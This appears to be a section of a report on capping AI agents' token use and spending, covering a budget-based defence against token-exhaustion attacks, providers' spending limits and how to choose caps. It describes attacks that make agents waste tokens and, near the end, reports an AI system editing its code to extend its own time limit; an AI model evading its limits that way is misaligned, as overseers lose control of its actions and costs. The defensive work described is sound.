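The two groups differed in three ways, so the test can't show which difference reduced token use. The token limit probably wasn't the cause. Use in the contract group varied by only about 3,200 tokens around its average, so few runs, if any, can have come near the 50,000-token limit. Without a contract, the spread was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, which suggests that a few very large runs account for much of the difference in token use.

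The contract group solved 37 problems and the other group 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Average token use per solved problem fell from about 57,700 to 6,500, so the contract was still worth using unless the five extra solutions were very valuable.

### A defence built for exhaustion attacks

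Chen and colleagues designed Bounded Autonomy for attacks that make an agent waste tokens. A supervising program outside the agent's control divides each task into a fixed set of subtasks, and the agent can't add more. The program then works as follows:

1. It gives each subtask a token budget once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask does not renew it.
2. Before every model call, it reserves the cost of the input plus the longest permitted output. Afterwards it records the actual use and returns the rest.
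3. When the agent reports that a subtask is complete, the program checks the underlying records, such as an order database, before it opens the next one.
4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the agent may resume from its last verified progress, using a separate pool that holds 10% of the total. The pool never refills, and a run gets at most three such attempts.

They tested it on 127 tasks, mostly simulated customer service, and compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets. This table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash under the heaviest version of each attack.

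| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Reduction | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The defence worked very well against oversized results but did little against false errors, which had not raised the total much. Under the heaviest attack on the history, the defence reduced the increase in the total, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%.

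Without an attack, both agents solved 76% of the tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. Chen and colleagues do not count how many legitimate tasks the budgets blocked. The budgets could have blocked a few without changing the overall success rate if the fixed structure helped with as many others. On the 39 retail tasks, success fell from 69% to 64%, a difference of only two tasks.

Task success depended more on recovery than on the budgets. With the recovery pool switched off, the success rate across the three attacks was 21% to 31%, compared with 55% to 64% with it on. A budget that ends the run without recovery would therefore have made most tasks under attack fail.

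The design depends on the supervising program staying secure and on someone knowing the subtasks in advance. Knowing them in advance is realistic for a refund but not for open-ended research. The design must also be recalibrated for each model and type of task. The airline tasks had only 23 training examples, so their budget depended heavily on the most demanding example. The tests used attacks fixed in advance, but an attacker who knew the budgets could try to stay just below them.

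### Providers' spending limits

An owner can also set a limit with the model provider, where the agent normally can't reach it. In late 2026, the options appeared in OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google's *Billing* for its Gemini models, and Mistral AI's *Usage limits*.

| Setting | What happens at the set amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, spend alert | Sends a notice, and requests continue |
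| OpenAI, enforced hard limit | Rejects requests |
| Anthropic, monthly cap for the customer's tier | Rejects requests until the next month |
| Anthropic, limit set by the customer | Rejects requests |
| Google Cloud, "Alerts only" | Sends a notice, and requests continue |
| Google Cloud, spend cap | Blocks new requests to one service in one project |
| Gemini, project cap | Stops requests after a delay |
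| Mistral AI, workspace limit | Rejects requests |

Budget settings that look similar can have different effects. At OpenAI, a monthly budget stops requests only if the owner also switches on enforcement. What the setting does has also changed over time. Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project limit that rejected further requests, but a notice quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* describes the monthly budget as a soft threshold that lets requests continue.

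Spending can exceed even enforced limits, because some of it is counted only after it happens. OpenAI warns of slight overspending while its limit takes effect. Google's billing data for Gemini can lag by about ten minutes, and agent sessions and batch jobs may run past the cap. At its average rate, the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour would have spent more than $8,000 during a ten-minute lag. When a customer reaches Google Cloud's cap, requests already in progress finish and the customer pays for them, while storage and machines that are still running continue to add charges.

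Some limits do not cover everything an agent uses. Anthropic notes that a limit on a customer's default workspace may not count usage from its managed agents, although the organisation-wide limit does. No model provider's limit would have covered the machines that the network-scanning agent rented from Amazon.

If a whole company shares one spending limit, a single agent that overspends can cause an outage for everyone. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, every API key in every project on that account stops working. Separate limits for each project are better at keeping the outage to the project that overspent.

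An agent may also retry after reaching the limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* warns that retrying won't restore access. Anthropic's tier cap returns the same general type of error as a brief traffic limit. The error message states when access resumes, but the response omits the field that tells a program how many seconds to wait. A program that treats the two errors alike could keep retrying until the next month, so it should read the more specific error code and stop.

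### Choosing a cap

Records of successful runs are a good starting point for setting a limit. Chen and colleagues began with the amount that was enough for 95% of their training tasks, adjusted it for prediction errors and added 2%. If an owner recalculates the 95% level using only runs that finished under an earlier cap, the new cap will usually be lower, because the longest runs are missing from the record. Chen and colleagues avoid this by not treating the amount an interrupted run had used as the full amount it needed.

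Averages can mislead in the same way. In another of Ye and Tan's tests, runs on logic puzzles with a 30-second limit took 6.9 seconds on average, yet 26% of runs timed out. The average apparently excludes those timeouts, since they alone would have raised it to at least 7.8 seconds.

A cap that covers 95% of runs can still do a lot of damage if the hard tasks are the long ones. Suppose an agent can complete these 1,000 tasks when nothing interrupts it:

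| Tasks | Number | Average tokens | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Hard, shorter half | 50 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Hard, longer half | 50 | 275,000 | 400,000 |

A cap of 150,000 tokens interrupts only 5% of the runs, but those runs are half the hard tasks. If a hard task is worth ten times as much as an easy one, the owner loses 26% of the total value to save 15% of the tokens. The 50 interrupted runs still use 7.5 million tokens and produce nothing.

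If ten stuck runs were added, each using 5 million tokens before anyone noticed, they would use 50 million in total. The cap of 150,000 would cut that to 1.5 million. A cap of 400,000 would cut it to 4 million without cutting off any of the hard tasks. When stuck runs are much longer than healthy ones, a generous cap prevents most of the waste.

If the owner can't tell which tasks are hard, the agent can stop at 150,000 tokens, save its work and ask for an extension. The longer hard tasks then need another 125,000 tokens on average, while starting over would take 275,000. Whether to grant the extension should depend on evidence of progress, since agents often predict success on runs that are about to fail.

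A single limit can't catch every kind of failure. A hung tool uses time but no tokens, and a loop of cheap calls may need a limit on steps. Chen and colleagues allowed each run at most 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, with two minutes for any one tool. A task also needs a limit on its total number of helpers, as well as a limit for each agent. If every agent may start three helpers, three levels of delegation can produce 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 helpers.

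These limits should be kept outside anything the agent can edit. In a 2024 paper, Sakana AI's developers reported that the AI Scientist, their system for running machine-learning experiments, had tried to extend its time limit by changing the code.

The owner also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches a limit. The controlling program should save the work, stop the helpers, shut down rented machines that are no longer needed and hand the task to a person with a note of what remains. If the limit interrupts a payment, the program should check whether the payment went through before anyone sends it again. These steps take some time and money, so the owner has to reserve part of the budget for them.
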